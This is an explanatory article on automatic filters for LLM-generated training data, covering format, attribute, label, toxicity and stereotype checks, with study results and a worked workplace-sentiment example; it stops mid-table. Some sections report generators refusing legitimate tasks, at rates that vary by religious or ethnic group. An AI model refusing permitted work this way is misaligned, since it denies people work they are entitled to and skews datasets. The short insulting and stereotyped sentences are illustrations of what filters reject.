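# Filters for LLM-generated training data: checking format, attributes, labels, toxicity and stereotypes

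## What do filters on generated text check, and why is the prompt not enough?

Filters for generated training data are automatic checks that keep or discard texts written by one language model to train another model. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Developers use language models to write training data mostly because people are slow and expensive. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, cite a comparison in which human labels for 3,000 film-review sentences cost $221 to $300 and took about 1,000 minutes. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produced 3,000 labelled examples in 46 minutes for $14.37. But a classifier trained on 6,000 generated sentences reached 76% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on the 3,000 human-labelled sentences.

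Around 2020, a typical filter was a small classifier trained on the real examples the developer had. It dropped generated sentences that seemed to belong to the wrong class. *The LLM Data Auditor* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence common today as generation, ranking and selection, with a second language model grading each candidate against a written rubric.

### From prompt to training set

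Suppose a developer wants a classifier that labels workplace messages as positive or negative in sentiment and works equally well whichever religious or ethnic group a message mentions. Real messages of this kind are scarce and private, so the developer uses a language model (the generator) to write 10,000 short ones. Every prompt names a religious or ethnic group that the message must mention, specifies positive or negative sentiment, and forbids insults and stereotypes.

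The sentiment is the requested label. The pipeline stores it with the message, and the new classifier will learn it as the right answer even if the message doesn't express that sentiment. The mention of the group is a target attribute, meaning any property the prompt specifies other than the label, such as a topic or writing style.

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source NVIDIA tool that runs such a pipeline from end to end. For the workplace messages, it would work roughly as follows. A sampler draws a group and a sentiment from proportions set by the developer, and the tool inserts both into a prompt template. The generator writes a message. Filters then check it and attach pass or fail marks, or scores. Some filters are fixed programs, and others are LLM judges, which are language models prompted to rate or classify a text. Messages that pass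 go into the retained set, which becomes the training data. Rejected messages stay on file with a list of the checks they failed, so the developer can find out what went wrong. The tool also has a preview, in which the developer generates a small sample, reads it and revises the prompt before starting the full run.

### How generators depart from the prompt

Most generated texts follow the prompt. *LentEx* (2026), a project on extracting entities that a text implies without naming, includes a manual check of 2,000 generated examples from 100 domains. The text matched the requested type in 98% of them, but the label was correct in only 91.5%. At that rate, 850 of the 10,000 workplace messages would have the wrong label, although sentiment is probably easier to label correctly than an implied entity.

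Broader tests of instruction-following give similar figures for single instructions but much lower ones for several at once. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which requirements accumulate. The models met 90.6% of individual semantic instructions, such as a tone or an audience. They met every instruction in 75.7% of tasks with one to three instructions, but in only 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20. They met only 37.5% of individual format rules, but these were deliberately awkward, such as placing a keyword at an exact word position, unlike "write one short message". The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because LLM judges assessed most of the semantic instructions and changing the judge moved a model's score by about seven points. The newest models were not among the 14.

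A model is much less likely to follow several instructions at once than to follow one. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to 12 simultaneous constraints, all of which a program could verify, and found that failures were nearly independent. If a generator meets each of *n* requirements independently with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability *pⁿ*. Each workplace message must meet five requirements: the right format, the right group, the right sentiment, no insults and no stereotypes. With 98% compliance on each, 0.98⁵ is about 0.90, so about 960 of the 10,000 messages would have at least one defect. With 90.6% compliance on each, about 3,900 would.

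Vasileva's constraints were deliberately hard. When given eight, the models met each one about 41% of the time on average and all eight in 5.7% of cases. Multiplying that average across eight constraints would give less than 0.1%. The real figure is higher, probably because a few strong models account for most of the successes. Better prompting did not solve the problem. Planning before writing made no difference, and with self-correction or the best of five attempts, the models met only one or two more constraints.

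A generator can also follow an instruction only partly. In *Gen-Review* (2025), a dataset of machine-written peer reviews, prompts for negative reviews always produced a rejecting score, but in a large majority of cases it was the lukewarm "Ok, but not good enough". Prompts for positive reviews almost always produced an 8 or a 9. If a workplace message labeled "negative" were just as mild, it might seem neutral to a reader, and the classifier would still learn it as negative.

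Telling a model what not to write works better than is often assumed, at least for single words. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested whether models could describe a word without using certain related words, as in the party game Taboo. One small Google model avoided the listed words in 34% of descriptions when the prompt did not mention the ban and in 91% when it did. An OpenAI model that reasons before answering reached 97%, and its remaining failures all involved variant forms of banned words.

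A ban in the prompt can fail more often when the model is already likely to produce the banned content. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) took 2,500 prompts, each with one expected one-word answer, and forbade that answer. The forbidden word still appeared in 5% of samples where the model had been unlikely to produce it without the ban, and in 44% where it had been very likely to. This evidence is limited to one small model and one-word answers. If the pattern holds for longer texts, stereotypes would be hard to ban through the prompt, because they are familiar associations and so often likely continuations.

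Generators pick up such associations in pretraining, from text that people wrote. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) found that models' answers to survey questions about these groups mirrored those of human participants, and that the same stereotypes appeared in the models' creative writing. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found stereotype bias in generated texts for religion, among other categories. Sentiment differed more between demographic groups when the prompt named the group explicitly, as every workplace prompt does.

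Sometimes the generator refuses to write the text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models, mostly small or old, on rewriting hateful posts in neutral language, a legitimate task. Refusal rates ran from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the dataset, counting rewrites that came with a moral lecture as refusals. Posts about nationality were 1.6 times as common among the refusals as in the data, and posts about religion 1.5 times. The workplace prompts contain no hate speech, so they should trigger fewer refusals, but a request for a negative message that mentions a religious group is similar enough to hate speech to cause some.

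The rate is lower for ordinary requests. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) ran an LLM judge five times over the 4.23 million GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in OpenOrca, a public training corpus. All five passes agreed that 1.28% of the answers did not deliver what was requested, while any single pass flagged 2.7% to 3.2%. Some of the flagged answers were honest replies to unanswerable questions, but human readers also found a few non-answers among the texts that all five passes had cleared, so 1.28% is probably low.

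Models can also fail in stranger ways. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) used nine open models to rewrite toxic sentences in German, Spanish, French and Russian. Besides refusing, models sometimes copied the toxic sentence unchanged, and one, Qwen 2.5, occasionally inserted Chinese into the text.

Models can also follow a prompt less accurately as a conversation gets longer. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, gave models a single standing instruction at the start of a 50-turn conversation, and average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. The best model lost up to 12%. Xu and colleagues saw no such decline between four and ten turns, so short sessions seem to avoid the problem. A developer can also avoid it by starting a new conversation for every batch, but then the generator has no record of what it has already written. Lingo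 and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, requested exam questions in 200 separate batches of five. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The share was only 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so the amount of repetition depends heavily on the subject. A repeated text may still satisfy its own prompt, so a filter that checks one text at a time will let it through.

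### The five filters

Each filter checks for one kind of departure from the prompt. A filter can be a rule (a fixed program such as a word count or a pattern match), a small classifier (a model trained for one sorting task), or an LLM judge.

| Filter | What it checks | Usual tool | A message that should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The output is one short message and nothing else | Rule | "Sure! Here is a positive message about a Buddhist colleague:" |
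| Attribute | The message mentions the group named in the prompt | Rule, small classifier or LLM judge | "Thanks to everyone who stayed late for the audit." (the prompt named Sikhs) |
| Label | The message has the requested sentiment | Small classifier or LLM judge | "Our Sikh colleagues' handover notes saved us a day." (the prompt specified negative) |
| Toxicity | The message contains no rude, disrespectful or hateful language, as the particular detector defines it | Small classifier | "The Polish contractors are idiots." |
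| Stereotype | The message contains no overgeneralisation about a social group that is widely held in some society | Small classifier or LLM judge | "Give Mei the budget, Chinese people are always good with numbers." |

The message about Mei would pass the other four filters if the prompt had specified a positive message that mentions Chinese people, because it is short, names the group, sounds friendly and contains no rude words. Unlike the toxicity and stereotype filters, the attribute and label filters need a record of what the prompt specified. For example, "Our Sikh colleagues' handover notes saved us a day" is a good message under a different request.

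### How a filter goes wrong

A rule gives a yes or a no. A classifier usually gives a score, most often between 0 and 1, and LLM judges can give one too. The threshold is the score at which the filter switches between keeping and discarding text. With a threshold of 0.5, a toxicity filter keeps a message that scores 0.2 and discards one that scores 0.7. The score need not be a probability, so a score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that 70% of messages with that score are toxic. Choosing the threshold is a separate problem, because moving it reduces one kind of error but increases another.

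Someone has to check both the kept and the discarded items by hand to count a filter's errors, and few projects publish the results. *VisionFoundry* (2026) publishes its results for 140 candidates. It generates training images, but the errors are calculated the same way for text.

| | Filter kept it | Filter discarded it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good candidate | 99 | 10 | 109 |
| Bad candidate | 1 | 30 | 31 |
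| Total | 100 | 40 | 140 |

The one bad candidate the filter kept is a false acceptance, and the ten good ones it discarded are false rejections. The retention rate is the share of candidates the filter kept, here 100 of 140, or 71%. The base rate is the share that had the defect before filtering, 31 of 140, or 22%. The percentage of bad candidates that got through depends on the denominator. The filter kept 3.2% of the bad candidates (1 of 31), while 1% of the retained set is bad (1 of 100).

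The retention rate is the easiest of these numbers to obtain and the least informative. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), an LLM reviewer kept 23,905 of 31,777 generated question-and-answer pairs on German law, about 75%. We can't tell from that rate alone how many of the 7,872 discarded pairs were bad, or how many bad pairs were kept.

When the base rate of bad examples is low, most of a filter's rejections can be mistakes. If 200 of the 10,000 workplace messages contain a stereotype (a base rate of 2%), a stereotype filter with the same error rates as the image filter would catch about 194 of them. It would also discard about 900 of the 9,800 good messages. More than four in five of its rejections would therefore be mistakes, compared with one in four in the image audit, where the base rate was 22%.

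## How are malformed outputs caught?

Developers usually run the format filter first because its rules take very little compute per text, and it spares an LLM judge from rating the sentiment of incomplete texts, such as half a sentence. They often prompt for JSON, a text format with named fields, because it makes the rules easier to write. A schema lists the fields an output must have, the type of value each one holds and any limits on it. For the workplace messages, it might require a "message" of 5 to 60 words and a "sentiment" that is either "positive" or "negative".

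| Check | An output that fails | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | `{"message": "Great work, Amir` | A JSON parser must be able to read it |
| Missing field | `{"message": "The rota is a mess again."}` | Every required field is present |
| Length | "Thanks." | 5 to 60 words |
| Truncated ending | "Our Hindu colleagues covered the late shift and the" | Final punctuation, or the generator's stop signal |
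| Refusal | "As an AI, I can't write negative messages about religious groups." | Phrase list, small classifier or LLM judge |
| Prompt repetition | "Write one short positive message that mentions a Sikh colleague." | Pattern match against the prompt |
| Wrong language | "Danke an alle für die Hilfe gestern." | Language classifier or alphabet check |
| Exact duplicate | The same message a second time | Comparison after removing case and spacing |
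| Near duplicate | The same message with one word changed | Limit on word overlap |

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) put the schema in the prompt for nine OpenAI and Anthropic models and classified the 1,126 failures in 3,997 attempts. Code fences, the marks that make a chat window display text as code, caused about 60% of the failures, overlong fields caused 23%, and values that broke a required pattern caused 11%. In another 3%, the model returned the schema itself instead of data. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 66% of attempts and the best GPT-5.6 model in 3.5%.

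A model may also repeat only a placeholder from the prompt. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, had to guard against replies such as "[city]" when asking for the name of a city.

*Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues, 2024) used a generator to rewrite labelled sentences so that each belonged to a different class but kept part of its original wording pattern. Regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, then removed rewrites that repeated the prompt, had the wrong format or broke off early. The paper doesn't report how many rewrites they removed. For a classifier trained with 70 labelled Yelp reviews, the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.23 with no filters, 0.27 with the regular expressions alone and 0.51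 with two further filters, one of them a label check. The gain from the regular expressions was smaller than the variation between runs.

### What simple rules remove by mistake

A length limit can easily be too tight. In Verma's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often exceeded limits of 250 and 400 characters, typically by 10% to 15%. When Verma rechecked the same 178 outputs against higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10.

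A length limit removes some kinds of text more often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to finish 24 runs, and in all of them the same field was too long on every attempt, probably because those questions needed longer answers. A dataset built this way would lack those questions. In the workplace data, a 60-word limit would tend to remove complicated grievances and praise with reservations, which are also harder to classify.

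Pattern rules can also reject valid but unusual outputs. Verma's schema required identifiers to start with a letter, so it rejected "888_7th_avenue", an entity named after its street address. *SeRL* (2025), a method in which a model generates its own training problems, excludes instructions that start with punctuation or a non-English character. Depending on how the developer defines "non-English", that rule could discard "Özlem covered the late shift again." A rule that requires a final full stop would reject many informal messages. Checking the generator's stop signal is safer, because it shows whether the model finished or reached its length limit.

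### Duplicates and the Self-Instruct rules

*Self-Instruct* (2022), by Wang, Kordi and colleagues, already used several of these rules. In it, GPT-3 wrote instructions for its own further training, starting from 175 human-written tasks. The filters dropped instructions that were too long or too short, and those with words such as "image" or "graph", because the model could only handle text. They also dropped exact duplicates, outputs that repeated the input, and examples with the same input but different outputs. A new instruction was added only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every existing instruction was below 0.7. The final set had 52,445 instructions.

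ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have *m* and *n* words and the shared sequence has *L*, the overlap is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*). For example, "Our Sikh colleagues' handover notes saved us a day" and "Our Polish colleagues' handover notes saved us a day" have nine words each and share eight, so their overlap is 16/18, or 0.89. A filter with a limit of 0.7 would remove the second message. But "The notes our Sikh team left spared everyone a day" shares only four words in order with the first message. Its overlap is 8/19, or 0.42, so the filter would keep it even though it is a paraphrase.

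Removing the Polish message would be a mistake for the workplace classifier, because pairs that differ only in the group help teach a classifier that the group doesn't affect the sentiment. A developer who wants such pairs can apply the overlap limit within each group instead of across the whole set.

The limit also strongly affects how much data is kept. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that a limit of 0.7 removed about half of the generated instructions, while 0.85 removed roughly 20%. *SeRL* still uses 0.7, with a length range of 3 to 150 words.

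### Refusals

A refusal is usually fluent and of reasonable length, and it can be valid JSON with an apology in the "message" field. The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI". In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), 93% of the responses flagged by a list of 31 phrases were refusals, but the list missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because they used indirect language. GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels on 94% of the 200 responses. The phrase list in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) did better, with 90% agreement, but WildGuard, a trained classifier, reached 96%.

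Phrase lists also discard legitimate texts. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling", which a search for "sorry" would flag as a refusal. A search for "I cannot help with that" would also flag a workplace message that quotes the phrase while complaining about a chatbot. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) avoids this problem by using an LLM judge to decide whether the text could itself be a social media post, and keeps it if so, even if it moralises. A developer could apply the same test to workplace messages.

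Other projects make refusals easier to recognise. Moskovskiy and colleagues trained a refusal classifier on answers and refusals they had prompted two models to write. Gebreegziabher and colleagues told the generator to reply "cannot generate counterfactual" if it could not do the task, which gives a filter a fixed phrase to match.

Discarding refusals can leave some groups with fewer examples than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested three models on 800 templates for harmful requests, filled in with 41 groups. Among religions, all three models refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. Refusals were also consistently common for Mexicans and rare for Americans, Canadians and the French. The models were right to refuse these requests, but the rates should not have depended on the group. Refusals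 show a related pattern on legitimate tasks. In the rewriting tests by Im and colleagues, refusal rates were highest on the dataset with the most group names.

Newer models still refuse some prompts, and the refusal rate can depend on details that should not matter. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), prompts on political topics included a short biography of the user. Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9% of these prompts, and GPT-6 Luna initially refused 2.4%. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, refused more often when the biography suggested that the user was conservative. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) identified 706 prompts that a model completed for some stated user identities and refused for others.

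*PersonaHate* (2026) notes that refusals can skew a dataset towards the groups and expressions that pass a model's safety filters. If the workplace generator refused 15% of requests about one group and 2% about another, 1,000 requests for each would produce 850 and 980 messages, and later filters could widen the gap. The developer can request more messages until each group reaches its quota, but the additional messages may be milder than the ones the generator refused to write.

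### Discard, repair, regenerate or constrain

Discarding a malformed text is simple and safe if failures are rare and evenly spread. Repairing it takes less compute than generating a new one, but the repair should only change the formatting around the text, such as a code fence, because a program can't reliably reconstruct the missing half of a sentence. The program also has to recheck the repaired text. In Verma's study, only 48% of the fenced outputs were valid after the fence was removed, and most of the others were too long.

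Regenerating malformed outputs usually works if the developer can pay for the extra model calls. Verma returned each error message to the model and allowed up to three more attempts per step, and 948 of 973 three-step runs finished. All 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts failed because of code fences, but retries eventually produced a valid output in 451 of these cases. In about a third of the retries, the error message mentioned only a parsing problem although the output also broke another rule. Verma therefore suggests removing the fence before writing the error message, but did not test this.

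Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of tokens that would break the schema to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If the allowed tokens at step *t* have a total probability of α*ₜ*, the rescaling divides each of their probabilities by α*ₜ*. A complete valid text of *n* tokens whose original probability was *P* therefore has a new probability of *P*/(α₁α₂…α*ₙ*).

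Constrained decoding can produce a different dataset from discarding malformed outputs. Suppose a generator writes equal numbers of positive and negative messages, but half of the negative ones break the format. Discarding the failures leaves two positive messages for every negative one. Constrained decoding would keep the numbers equal, but it would change a quarter of all outputs from what the model would otherwise have written.

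### Does constrained decoding make the content worse?

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, argue that forcing a model to follow a schema can make its answers worse. If a model would otherwise start with "The answer is", the schema makes it start with a brace, to which it had given a very low probability, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that start. In their example, a model solving 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 under the constraint answered 27, the value of the expression in brackets, instead of 14. When they let a model with about a billion parameters write an unconstrained draft before applying the constraint, its score on school maths problems rose from 15.2% to 39.0%.

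Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) defend the method in *Constrained Decoding*. None of the α values can exceed 1, so dividing by them can't reduce the probability of a correct answer, provided that the schema allows that answer and the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same. In their tests of eleven open models, constrained decoding generally matched or beat unconstrained decoding when both used the same prompt and output format. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in the prompt.

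The two positions are more compatible than they look. Reddy and colleagues improved results by adding a draft, which changes the model's context before it answers. Nguyen and colleagues also count a correct answer as wrong if it is in the wrong format. This is reasonable if the developer would discard the answer, but not if a program could repair it.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, also tried to recover answers from malformed outputs, and measured the effects of requesting a format and of constrained decoding separately. In six open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6 points but raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. For a developer who would discard every invalid output, the gain in valid outputs probably outweighs the loss in accuracy from constrained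 decoding.

Some newer closed models lose little or no accuracy when their output is constrained to a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were slightly more accurate with constrained JSON than in free text. But a model that handles one format well may fail with another. GPT-5.4 nano did well with constrained JSON but lost 59 points on maths problems in constrained XML, where it wrote placeholders instead of solving them. Providers can also reject complicated schemas. In one test in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), rejections rose from 4.5% of calls for the simplest schemas to 91% for the most complex.

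Most of this evidence comes from maths and logic, but training data also needs good and varied writing. Lee and colleagues found that requesting LaTeX, a typesetting format, lowered LLM-judged writing quality by about 5 to 16 points in five models, and removing the markup before judging made little difference. Parikh asked 44 models to pick any word. "Serendipity" made up 41% of the answers in plain text and 64% when the prompt requested JSON, and the number of different answers fell from 52 to 36. Across all of Parikh's prompts, enforcing the schema had almost no additional effect, so the loss of variety came from the request for JSON.

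The safest approach is to let the model write freely and add the format afterwards. When Lee and colleagues used a second call to reformat a free answer, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two, but the second call roughly doubled the number of tokens. The workplace pipeline doesn't need that call because it already has the requested group and sentiment. The generator can write a plain message, and a program can add the fields.

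### Valid outputs with wrong content

An output can pass a format check and still be wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract facts from documents and transcripts. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.3% of its outputs, but only 79.8% of the values exactly matched the reference, with "United States" counted as wrong where the reference was "American". In *Self-Instruct*, one of the authors reviewed 200 examples that had passed the filters. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the output was correct in only 58%.

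Perfect formatting can also be a sign of repetitive text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), all 1,000 maths texts from a small Qwen 3 model had the required problem and solution sections, while only 68% of those from SmolLM2 had complete solutions. The SmolLM2 data still trained a better model, which the paper attributes to its variety. Identical wording opened 115 of the Qwen texts, while no opening appeared more than three times in the SmolLM2 texts.

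## How is it checked that a text has the attribute that was requested?

An attribute filter checks each text for the attribute its prompt requested. A mention of a group is one of the easier attributes to check. A reading level, a dialect or a personality trait is harder, because no single word proves that the text has it.

### Keyword lists, classifiers and LLM judges

The simplest tool is a keyword list, which accepts a message if it contains a listed word. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, compiled lists for four identities. A simple statistical model picked out the 20 words most strongly associated with each identity in online comments, and the researchers removed irrelevant ones by hand. They used the lists to edit comments and warned that they were incomplete. As a filter for workplace messages, the lists would get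 only the first of these four right, assuming that the developer accepts indirect references:

| Message | Requested group | Listed word in the message | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our Muslim colleagues covered the late shift." | Muslims | "muslim" | Keep |
| "Yusuf sent the report before breaking his Ramadan fast." | Muslims | None | Keep |
| "Jack brought his boyfriend to the summer party." | Gay people | None | Keep |
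| "The third-floor bathroom is out of order again." | Transgender people | "bathroom" | Discard |

"Bathroom" is on the transgender list presumably because many of the comments discussed laws about who may use which one.

A trained classifier can use the whole text. It converts the text into a list of numbers (a vector) and calculates a score from them. But it needs labelled examples, and it learns whatever distinguishes those with different labels, which may be the same few words that a keyword list would contain.

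An LLM judge needs only a written definition of the attribute, such as "refers to Muslims, directly or indirectly". It can recognise a mention of Ramadan as an indirect reference without a list of festivals, and it can decide which of two texts is clearer or more formal. But it usually takes much more compute per text than a small classifier.

Any of these tools can check that an attribute is present or that the generator has removed it. A developer might want, for example, a second version of each workplace message that doesn't mention the group. Removal is harder to check because the tool has to rule out every reference to the group, whereas one clear mention is enough to show that the group is present. A gap in a keyword list also causes opposite errors in the two checks. A filter whose list lacks "Ramadan" wrongly rejects the message about Yusuf if the prompt requested a mention of Muslims,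 and wrongly accepts it if the prompt told the generator to remove every reference to Islam.

### Removing an identity from online comments

Fryer and colleagues wanted to test whether toxicity classifiers react to the mention of a group in a harmless comment. They needed pairs of comments that were as similar as possible, with only one mentioning the group. They started with comments of 10 to 45 words from Civil Comments, a public dataset. At least 80% of annotators had said that each comment referred to the group, and at most 10% had considered it toxic. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, received each comment with an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims" and wrote up to 16 rewrites.

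Simple rules removed rewrites that copied the comment or repeated the prompt. The others had to pass three checks, each with a threshold of 0.5:

- **BLEU**, which measures how many words and short word sequences the rewrite shares with the original, had to be above 0.5.
- **BERTScore**, which compares the meaning of the two texts by matching words with similar vectors, also had to be above 0.5.
- **An attribute classifier** with two layers had to indicate that the rewrite no longer mentioned the identity. The researchers had trained it on comments that people had labelled for identity, plus 20,000 that mentioned none of the identities in the study.

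The program ranked the remaining rewrites by the average of BLEU and BERTScore and sent only the top one to the human raters, three of the paper's authors. If no rewrite passed, it ran the generation again, up to five times. The raters counted a rewrite as good if it was fluent, contained no direct or indirect reference to the identity, deserved the same toxicity label as the original and scored at least 2 out of 4 for similarity of meaning.

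The main experiment compared LaMDA with three other methods on 200 comments about Islam. The first deleted the listed keywords, and the second replaced them with Christian equivalents, such as "church" for "mosque". The third was Polyjuice, an earlier rewriting model based on GPT-2, whose output went through the same filters as LaMDA's.

| Method | Rewrites rated | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Same label | Good overall |
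|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting keywords | 200 | 46.6% | 87.6% | 99.5% | 33.0% |
| Swapping keywords | 200 | 96.5% | 88.7% | 100.0% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2% | 15.4% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 191 | 95.7% | 71.1% | 96.3% | 62.3% |

The attribute classifier had accepted all of the LaMDA rewrites in the table, but 28.9% of them still referred to Islam. About 85% of the Polyjuice rewrites it accepted also did. One of these contained the words "islam" and "islamic", so a keyword list would have caught an error that the classifier missed.

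A second experiment used about 100 comments for each of four identities. LaMDA's top rewrites removed the reference to the identity in 67.0% of cases for Islam, 58.4% for Judaism, 54.6% for gay, lesbian and other non-straight identities, and 43.9% for transgender identity. Across all four, 187 of the 387 top rewrites (48%) were good.

For 105 of the 200 that failed, one annotator found a plausible rewrite further down the ranking, so LaMDA had written a usable text but the program had picked a different one. Choosing those rewrites instead would have raised the success rate to 75%. The ranking may partly explain these failures, because it favoured rewrites that stayed close to the original, and leaving a reference in place changes less than removing it. Fryer and colleagues also thought that the classifier's threshold of 0.5 needed further tuning.

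They then scored the good pairs with Perspective, a toxicity classifier that estimates how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic. In the second experiment, the average score fell by 0.25 when LaMDA removed a reference to a non-straight identity, by 0.15 for Islam, 0.11 for Judaism and 0.10 for transgender identity. Nearly all annotators had considered the original comments harmless, so the drops mostly reflect how much mentioning the identity raises Perspective's score. Swapping Islam for Christianity lowered the score by only 0.05, which suggests that Perspective scores mentions of the two religions similarly, though that figure comes from 16 pairs. In the workplace data, a message could therefore pass the attribute filter because it names a group and then fail the toxicity filter for the same reason.

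### Implicit references and obvious ones

Many of the hardest references to remove are implicit. One example in the rating guide is a state trying to pass a "bathroom bill", which refers to transgender people without naming them. Replacing "transgender athletes" with "cisgender athletes" (athletes who are not transgender) still alludes to transgender people, because people rarely write "cisgender" in any other context. In a test on 20 comments, keyword swapping removed the reference to transgender identity in only 42.1% of cases.

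When the attribute has to be present, a classifier can have the opposite problem and favour texts that name it outright. If most of its training examples contain the word "Muslim", it will probably give "Our Muslim colleagues covered the late shift" a higher score than the message about Yusuf's fast. Filtering would then leave a dataset in which nearly every message names the group directly. A sentiment classifier trained on that dataset would have few examples of messages that mention a group indirectly, as colleagues often do, through a name, a festival or a family member.

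A classifier may also be applied to text that differs from its training data. Fryer and colleagues trained theirs on internet comments from 2015 to 2017 and applied it to machine-written rewrites. Each rewrite was also an attempt to hide something the classifier was supposed to find. The study didn't measure how many of the classifier's errors came from this mismatch.

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, did the reverse and trained an attribute classifier on generated text. GPT-3.5 wrote news articles set on a requested continent, and the classifier learned from these articles with the requested continent as the correct answer. This is risky if the generator often ignores the request, but a manual check of 100 articles found that 96% had the right location. The researchers then compared the classifier with human annotators on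 100 articles of each kind:

| Articles | Agreement with human annotators |
|---|---|
| Real *New York Times* articles | 96% |
| Generated, with a location in the prompt | 95% |
| Generated, without a location in the prompt | 82% |

The classifier worked well on human text even though its training data contained none. It did worse on articles generated without a location. Yu and colleagues attribute this to more of those articles having no clear setting. The human annotators could answer "unknown", but the classifier had been trained to choose only among six continents. A filter has to recognise texts that lack the requested attribute, so its training data should include some.

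### Attributes that interfere with the label

Some attributes make it unclear which label fits a text. Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to suggest subtopics for each class of news article and then put them into the prompts, a method they call AttrPrompt. For the class "economy", ChatGPT suggested the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturing companies, among other subtopics. An article on this would also fit the class "international business", but the pipeline would label it only "economy".

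They therefore filtered the subtopics before generating any articles. ChatGPT listed the five classes most similar to the intended one and checked whether each subtopic was related to any of them. If it was, the subtopic was no longer available for the intended class. This increased the cost of generation by 6% to 17%, and the accuracy of the classifier trained on the data rose on all four datasets:

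| Dataset | Without the value filter | With the value filter |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 61.7% | 66.1% |
| Reddit posts | 61.2% | 63.3% |
| StackExchange questions | 45.9% | 49.0% |

Filtering attribute values is efficient because one bad subtopic can lead to many bad texts. But it also removes borderline cases, which a classifier may need to learn too. For a task where texts can have several labels, Yu and colleagues merged similar subtopics and gave the generated texts the labels of every class those subtopics belonged to.

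Generators can also link attributes that the prompt treats as separate. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,048 rewriting requests. Programs measured each text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, which placed it at a point in a four-dimensional space. A request such as "make this harder to read" is an arrow in that space, and so is the change the model actually makes. The score is the size of the part of the actual change at right angles to the request, divided by the size of the whole change. A perfect rewrite would score 0. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median of 0.718, equivalent to moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction.

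When asked only for harder text, the model also made the text more formal. The median error was 0.535 for requests that went against this tendency, such as a request for harder but less formal text, and 0.404 for requests that went along with it. Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Choosing the best of four attempts helped, but each further doubling brought only a small gain. The study predates the current generation of models, which may do better. A filter that checks only the requested attribute can't detect such side effects, so a developer who wants other properties to stay constant has to measure those as well.

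The filter can create a link between an attribute and the label. Suppose the generator writes 500 positive and 500 negative messages about Muslims, and the positive ones more often refer to the group indirectly, for example by mentioning Eid sweets. If the filter therefore keeps only 80% of the positive messages but 95% of the negative ones, 400 positive and 475 negative messages remain. The remaining messages about Muslims are 54% negative, and a classifier trained on them could learn to associate the group with negative sentiment. The developer can detect this by calculating the retention rate for each combination of group and sentiment.

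### Checking the direction of an edit

Attributes such as clarity are matters of degree, so it is often easier to compare two texts than to score one. Li, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, did this with follow-up questions from a medical forum on Reddit. For each of six attributes, Llama 3.1 405B rewrote a question to make it better and, separately, to make it worse. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, then ranked the original and the two rewrites on that attribute. The filter, part of a method called ALFA, kept a pair of questions only if the judge had ranked them in the intended order. This table shows the percentage of pairs it kept:

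| Attribute | Better vs worse rewrite | Better rewrite vs original | Original vs worse rewrite |
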